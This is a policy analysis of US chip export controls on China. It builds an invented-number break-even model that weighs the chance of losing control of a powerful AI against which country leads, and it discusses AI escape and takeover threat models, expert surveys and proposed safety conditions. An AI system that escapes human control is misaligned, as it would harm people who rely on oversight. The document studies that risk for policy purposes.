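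Six weeks is about a sixth of an eight-month lead over China. Doubling the compute gap might add seven and a half months to that lead, and if leaders spent the same share of the extra time on safety work, they would gain about five more weeks for it. If Anthropic will accept a longer wait only when American law imposes it on other companies too, competition from other American companies is probably the main reason it doesn't wait longer already, since such a law would not bind DeepSeek or Moonshot. Karpf objects to leaving these decisions to the companies at all, because Anthropic has a strong commercial interest in how fast the industry moves.

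### What denial does to the chance of an agreement

*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, argues that American controls have blocked progress on international AI safety rules, which could not work without China. It notes that Amodei warned in 2017 that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", and criticises him for now wanting to win that race. He could reply that the race exists whether or not he wants it, and that a narrow lead would make it more dangerous.

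China has joined some AI agreements despite the chip controls. It signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023, two weeks after Washington tightened its chip rules. A year later, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither agreement included inspections or required either country to give up anything it badly wanted. Nobody has tried to negotiate a limit on frontier training that would require such a sacrifice, with or without the controls.

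Supporters hope that denial will eventually make China more willing to accept such a limit. The history of arms control offers some evidence for and against this. The Soviet Union rejected international control of nuclear weapons in 1946, when it had none, and signed the first treaty limiting long-range missiles in 1972, once it had roughly caught up. A country that is behind may see a limit as a way to keep it there. But when the United States placed new missiles in Europe in 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out, and four years later Moscow agreed to a treaty eliminating that whole class of weapon. Pressure may have helped, although a new Soviet leader had also come to power.

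China has shown that it can retaliate against trade restrictions. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by firms on its blacklists. Within two weeks, Beijing announced sweeping controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and by November both governments had suspended their measures for a year. Rhodium Group expects that fear of retaliation will keep Washington from enforcing chip controls consistently. Half-enforced controls could combine the safety drawbacks of strict controls and of no controls, because they would cause resentment without lengthening the lead very much.

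The Cairo Review also warns of war. If either government believed the other was close to a decisive advantage, it might attack data centres, or China might move against Taiwan, which makes most of the best AI chips. Chip denial plausibly adds to this danger by reducing what China would lose if Taiwan's factories stopped working. But China would also lose much of its foreign trade in a war, and Beijing has other reasons to act or to wait, since tension over Taiwan began more than seven decades before the chip controls. Even a small added risk could matter a great deal, because the war would be between two nuclear powers.

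Any agreement on training would depend on each side being able to check what the other was doing. Patel and colleagues point out that when Chinese companies rent chips outside China, the United States can monitor how the chips are used and cut off access almost at once. This advantage is smaller if suppliers know as little about their customers as they knew about Megaspeed. In Rhodium Group's permissive scenario, American cloud companies would run the data centres themselves. That would make monitoring easier, but Chinese developers would have more compute and the American lead would shrink. If the new rule instead moves that training to Huawei chips inside China, the American lead will be longer for a time, but American officials will know less about what Chinese developers are doing.

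## How the weight given to each risk changes the case for chip denial

Who leads in AI development matters for power concentration only if the AI stays under control. A policy that changes who leads may also change how likely it is that the AI will stay under control.

### The break-even point

Suppose that one developer will eventually train an AI powerful enough either to escape control or to make its owner's power permanent, and that this developer will be American or Chinese. Let p be the chance that it loses control, and L the harm if it does. If it keeps control, the average harm is U under an American developer and R under its Chinese rival. These averages cover everything from good government to endless dictatorship, so U is above zero if an American president or company might abuse the AI. With q as the chance that the rival leads, the expected harm when the AI stays under control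 is

C = qR + (1 − q)U

and the total expected harm is

pL + (1 − p)C

Denying chips to the rival lowers q by some amount δ. It also changes p by some amount ε. This change is negative if the leader spends a longer lead on testing, and positive if fear and resentment make both countries hurry. The new total is

(p + ε)L + (1 − p − ε)[C − δ(R − U)]

Subtracting the old total from the new one gives the change in expected harm:

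ε(L − C) − (1 − p − ε)δ(R − U)

Denial helps if the result is negative. The ε term is the added harm from losing control more often. It contains L − C instead of L because a loss of control replaces whatever harm people would have done with the AI. The δ term is the benefit of a less dangerous leader, which counts only if the AI stays under control.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Let L be 100, R 40 and U 20. The rival has a 20% chance of leading, denial lowers that by 10 percentage points, and p is 10%. C is then 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 20 = 24, and the total is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 24 = 31.6. If denial leaves p alone, C falls to 22 and the total to 29.8, so denial removes 1.8 units of harm. Each percentage point that denial adds to p puts back 0.78 units, because the harm rises from 22 to 100 in one case out of a hundred. Denial therefore stops paying once it raises p by

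1.8 / 0.78 ≈ 2.3 percentage points

In general, the break-even value of ε is

ε* = (1 − p)δ(R − U) / [L − C + δ(R − U)]

If p is 50% instead of 10%, the break-even is about 1.3 points, because half the time no human leader remains. If R is 80, the break-even is 7.3 points. If R equals U, it is zero, and the case for denial has to rest on something else. If denial lowers p, both parts of the formula favour it whenever R is greater than U.

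Multiplying L, R and U by the same number doesn't change the break-even. Counting future generations therefore doesn't necessarily strengthen the case for caution, because it makes both extinction and a permanent dictatorship worse. But someone who expects every dictatorship to fall eventually might multiply only L by ten, which would lower the break-even to 0.2 points.

When ε is uncertain, only its average matters. Someone who sees a 60% chance that denial lowers p by 2 points and a 40% chance that it raises p by 6 points expects an average rise of 1.2 points. With the original numbers, that person should still support denial.

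So far p has been the same for both developers. Suppose instead that the rival has a 15% chance of losing control and the American developer 10%. Moving 10 points of q from the rival to the American developer then lowers the overall chance of losing control by 0.10 × 5, or half a point, which offsets an increase of about the same size from racing. The break-even rises to 2.7 points rather than 2.8 because a loss of control adds less harm under a developer that would have done more harm anyway.

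A separate term, ΔM, measures how much denial changes the expected harm from misuse and accidents. It would be negative if denial delayed dangerous open-weight models, and positive if denial pushed Chinese developers into secrecy. With the original numbers, a ΔM of −0.5 raises the break-even to 2.9 points, and a ΔM of +0.5 lowers it to 1.7.

### What surveys can and cannot supply

Published estimates of p vary considerably. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of an AI catastrophe that ends humanity at 10–20%, and adds that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess". Forecasters in an earlier tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%.

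Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 on the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. The question didn't separate loss of control from other causes, such as engineered diseases, so p is probably lower than these figures.

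The disagreement changes the break-even only a little. With the other invented numbers unchanged, the break-even is 2.5 points if p is 3% and 2.1 points if p is 20%. Doubling R has a far larger effect than any choice of p in that range.

Saeri and colleagues come closer to giving a probability for each type of catastrophe by 2030. If companies and governments carry on as usual, the experts they surveyed put weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%, power centralization at 18.0% and misalignment at about 17%. The highest figure, 21.5%, is for AI with dangerous capabilities, a category that includes harm from misuse, misalignment and other failures. Because the categories overlap, adding the figures would count some catastrophes twice. The survey's threshold for a catastrophe is also low, so the 17% for misalignment is for something much milder than the loss of control in the formula.

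The survey does suggest that ΔM deserves attention. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, they picked weapons and cyberattacks most often, slightly ahead of power centralization. Someone who shares that ranking should judge chip denial largely by whether it delays dangerous models that anyone can download.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey also provides some evidence about U. The median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that, with rapid AI progress, two of today's eight largest democracies, which include the United States, would become authoritarian by 2040. The question wasn't specifically about an American lead, but it would be hard to accept that forecast and also set U near zero.

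None of these surveys included a question about how much chip denial would change q or p. The case for denial depends mostly on those two changes and on the gap between R and U, so people have to estimate the changes using their own judgement.

### Three doctrines

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. According to the dominance doctrine, the first country or company to build superintelligence will be able to neutralise its opponents easily and keep its position for good. This assumes that the builders can control the system. Supporters of the extinction doctrine agree about how powerful the AI would be but expect people to lose control of it. Supporters of the replacement doctrine think AI will take over much of human work without giving anyone an unbeatable military advantage or ending civilisation.

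The table gives each doctrine invented values in the same spirit, with L, q and δ as before.

| Doctrine | p | R | U | Harm removed if denial leaves p unchanged | Break-even rise in p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 2% | 80 | 20 | 5.9 | 7.9 points |
| Extinction | 90% | 80 | 20 | 0.6 | 0.8 points |
| Replacement | 0% | 10 | 8 | 0.2 | 0.2 points |

The dominance and extinction doctrines have the same R and U here, so the difference in p alone makes denial about ten times more valuable to the dominance camp than to the extinction camp. For someone who believes that loss of control is 90% likely, lowering p by one percentage point removes 0.7 units of harm, slightly more than denial removes by changing who leads. They will therefore judge denial almost entirely by its effect on p, including whether it makes a worldwide halt more or less likely. For the replacement camp, denial prevents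 so little catastrophe that lost sales or Chinese retaliation could easily outweigh the benefit, although there may be ordinary military reasons for it.

Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts hedge between doctrines. For someone who thinks the dominance and extinction doctrines are equally likely, the break-even is 4.4 points, so even a strong fear of extinction doesn't remove the case for denial if the other possibility is a permanent Chinese dictatorship.

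Amadori and colleagues themselves point out a weakness in the dominance doctrine, the risk of a coup inside the winning country. If this risk raises U from 20 to 60, the harm that denial removes falls from 5.9 to 2.0. The break-even falls less, to 5.2 points, because losing control of the AI adds less harm when keeping control would probably have turned out badly too.

### Caution and competition

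In 2021 Holden Karnofsky described a similar disagreement in the essay *How to make the best of the most important century?* People who take the "competition" frame care most about which governments and companies lead in AI. People who take the "caution" frame think the worst outcomes come from building powerful AI too fast, whoever builds it. They want countries to trust each other more. Actions that look important in one frame often look harmful in the other.

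Karnofsky takes both frames seriously but fears that people will overrate competition. Helping good people beat bad people is more exciting than avoiding a disaster with no villain, and people tend to be overconfident about who the good ones are. Speeding up one's own side can also be lucrative. In the formula, these biases would make people exaggerate R − U and forget ε.

Karnofsky considers the difficulty of alignment an important open question. He cites an informal survey of about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, whose answers about the danger ranged from below 5% to above 95%. With the original numbers, the break-even is 2.4 points if p is 5% and 0.1 points if p is 95%. The choice of p hardly matters between 5% and 20%, but a p of 95% almost eliminates the benefit of changing who leads.

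Karnofsky's essay also describes a danger the formula leaves out. Several powers might all have advanced AI under control and then compete furiously or go to war. He ranks this second only to misaligned AI among the outcomes he fears. Denial makes this outcome less likely if one side pulls far ahead. If denial instead leaves two nearly equal powers that trust each other less, the formula understates the harm denial does.

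### Amodei's case for denial

Karnofsky noted that someone in the caution frame might still want one country to hurry, so that it has a long enough lead to take its time later. Amodei's case for denying chips to China also seeks such a lead but relies less on hurrying. Holding a rival back lengthens a country's lead without reducing the time it has for care, whereas speeding up does reduce that time.

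In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says that the United States should not sell chips, chip-making tools or data centres to the Chinese Communist Party, and calls this perhaps the most important single action available. He compares such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. China is several years behind in producing the best chips in quantity, and he expects powerful AI to arrive within those years. Denial would then give democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully.

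He said in a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, that if the United States were two years ahead, for example, it might spend six months of that lead on safety. Suppose, with the original invented numbers, that the extra care lowers p from 10% to 8%. Denial then removes 3.4 units of harm instead of 1.8, and almost half of that benefit comes from the extra care. Someone who thinks American and Chinese leaders are equally dangerous could support denial for this reason alone.

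This part of the case depends on whether leaders would spend the time on safety, and a quarter of the present eight-month lead is only two months. Amodei would use a law to keep American companies from racing each other, but Congress has not passed one. He admitted in the interview that the plan might be futile, and he concedes in his essay that taking time for safety conflicts with staying ahead of authoritarian countries.

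In his US Senate testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), Amodei's colleague Tarun Chhabra gave a reason to expect a large δ. He said China has the electricity and engineers it needs and lags meaningfully only in compute. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. If chips are all that holds Chinese developers back, withholding them should change who leads more than any other measure could.

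But δ is smaller if Chinese developers are already well behind. If denial lowers q from 9% to 2%, the break-even is 1.6 points instead of 2.3. The case for tightening chip controls is therefore stronger if Chinese companies are about to catch up than if existing controls have already kept them far behind.

### Critics who fear escalation

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely, partly because it could "cash in" some of its lead to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues reply that for this plan to work, China would have to refrain from attacking while it still could, and the American government would have to want to use its lead for safety, although the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. They add that an American monopoly might empower a dictator at home. In the formula, these objections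 correspond to higher values of ε and U and an added term for the harm from war.

Rendall and colleagues see several routes to war. Governments can count planes and missiles but can't easily count AI, so each side might overestimate its strength and expect to win. A government that feared a sudden attack might let AI systems make decisions about nuclear weapons to save time. They also give reasons to doubt that war would break out. Politicians may regard superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless.

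Even a small added risk of war would substantially weaken the case for denial. If a war had a severity of 50 and denial made it one percentage point more likely, denial would add 0.5 to expected harm. With the original numbers, that would remove more than a quarter of denial's benefit and lower the break-even to 1.7 points.

Most of these objections, however, are to racing, which is a different policy from denying chips. A country could withhold chips from a rival while slowing down its own companies. Rendall and colleagues take the loosening of American chip controls as a sign that Washington has not consistently been racing, which suggests that Beijing might see tighter controls as a sign that it is. How China interprets tighter controls probably depends on what the United States does at home. *Against racing to AGI* leaves room for carefully designed deterrence alongside cooperation, so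 opposing a race doesn't rule out every restriction on a rival.

Rendall and colleagues are most hopeful about joint research on AI safety. It could lower p for whichever developer came first, so nobody would need to predict who that will be. They are less hopeful about lasting limits on AI development, because better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If they are right, chip denial will eventually stop working for the same reason.

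### Nationality as a stand-in for danger

A government that denies chips by nationality uses the amount of compute as a proxy for how dangerous an AI could be, and the location of the developer's headquarters as a proxy for what the developer would do with it.

*The LLM Mirage* (2026) criticises using compute as a proxy for whether AI can become a weapon. Agencies like compute because they can set thresholds, license shipments and inspect data centres, but they can't identify dangerous uses this way. This objection is strong for surveillance, since facial recognition needs little compute, but weaker for loss of control, where the main worry is the most capable models, which take many chips to train.

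Petrova and Burden's safety test gives a rough check of how well nationality identifies careful developers. Suppose a company could buy chips only if its best model passed 70% of the test's scenarios. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would qualify. Six companies would fail: xAI, Meta, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. A ban on Chinese companies would stop three of those six and none of the companies that qualified. With a pass mark of 60%, only Meta and Mistral would fail. The same ban would then stop three companies that passed and miss both that failed.

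The test measures how models behave, but not how carefully a company guards its weights or isolates its agents. Even so, nationality looks like a poor way to choose between developers on safety, unless the aim is to protect the lead of the two or three best ones.

Nationality is a better guide to the political system a developer operates under than to how careful the developer is. A developer based in Beijing has to answer to the Chinese government, however careful its engineers are. That is the reason to use nationality for someone worried mainly about power concentration, but it is a serious drawback for someone worried about misalignment or misuse, because a Chinese company can't get more chips by testing its models better. Some private companies use similar rules. According to Chhabra, Anthropic has refused since September 2025 to serve companies anywhere that are majority-owned by entities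 headquartered in restricted regions such as China.

In June 2026, the US government applied a far blunter test to models instead of chips. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a letter that required a licence before anyone could transfer Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. The requirement covered citizens of close allies as well as Russians. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July with tighter guardrails, so within weeks a condition on how the company ran that model had replaced a rule based on nationality.

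### Conditions on conduct

A government could make such conditions its main policy and treat developers according to what they do. Amodei proposes rules of this kind for frontier developers in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Outside experts would test models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Companies would also have to protect their weights and promptly report serious incidents.

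He would apply these rules alongside chip denial, but a government could also use them to decide who gets chips. Any company, Chinese or American, could then buy or rent chips if it passed the tests, secured its model weights and accepted inspections. This approach would cover careless American developers, which nationality rules exempt, and give Chinese developers a reason to improve their safety and security.

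Enforcing the conditions abroad would be hard. American inspectors can visit a data centre in Texas far more easily than one in Inner Mongolia. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that present export controls already rely on governments being able to check who uses a chip after its sale and for what purpose, but provide no way to do so. Conditions on conduct would require even more checking. Chips that report their location, or stop working unless the seller renews a licence, might eventually help.

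A company's good conduct also doesn't bind its government. A Chinese developer could pass every test, and its government could then order it to build a surveillance system. Conditions on conduct can therefore lower p and the harm from misuse and accidents, but they do little to lower R.

Safety conditions suit rented chips better than sold ones, because the United States can cut off a customer that breaks them. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei said he was less immediately concerned about rental for that reason, but he still wanted to stop large-scale rental eventually, because the customer keeps any model it has already trained. Under the new remote-access rule, US officials could test this approach by licensing large rentals only to companies that accept safety checks.

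Amodei's proposed coalition combines the two approaches at the level of countries. Members would share chips and chip-making equipment with each other, deny them to adversaries, coordinate their safety rules and reject AI-powered repression. Democracies would start it, but other countries could join once they met its standards, and ideally the whole world would. This gives governments a reason to meet those standards, which a fixed list of countries would not. China could not join without giving up much of its surveillance of its own citizens, so its companies would probably remain excluded for the foreseeable future.

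### Which policy suits which weights

The next table compares denial with the alternatives under four sets of weights. In it, denial leaves p unchanged, conditions on conduct lower p by 2 points, and a negotiated limit on every developer cuts p in half. These effects are invented, like the other numbers, and the table leaves out misuse, accidents and war.

| Weights | Denial | Conditions on conduct | Both | Limit on everyone |
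|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 1.8 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Loss of control likely (p = 50%) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 19.0 |
| Rival far more dangerous (R = 80) | 5.4 | 1.4 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Leaders equally dangerous (R = U = 20) | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 4.0 |

Chip denial is the strongest single measure for someone who expects AI to stay under control and thinks a Chinese lead would be far worse than an American one. That person can accept a fairly large increase in race pressure and still support denial.

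Conditions on conduct work better than denial if the leaders are about equally dangerous, or if most of the harm comes from accidents and misuse by outsiders. They are also the better choice for someone who thinks denial raises p by more than the break-even amount.

Combining chip denial with conditions on conduct makes sense for anyone who takes both misalignment and a Chinese dictatorship seriously, because the combined benefit is almost the sum of the separate benefits. Amodei's argument about the buffer practically requires both, since without conditions on conduct, competition between American companies could keep ε from ever becoming negative.

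A limit on everyone is worth most to people who think loss of control is likely. Its value also depends on whether governments can agree on it, so denial's effect on the chance of a deal matters. Suppose a limit has a 50% chance of success without denial. If p is 50%, lowering that chance by about 6 points would cancel denial's whole advantage. With the original numbers, denial would have to lower the chance by about 47 points, which would nearly rule out a deal. If R is 80, denial would remove more harm than the limit even if it prevented a deal that was otherwise certain.
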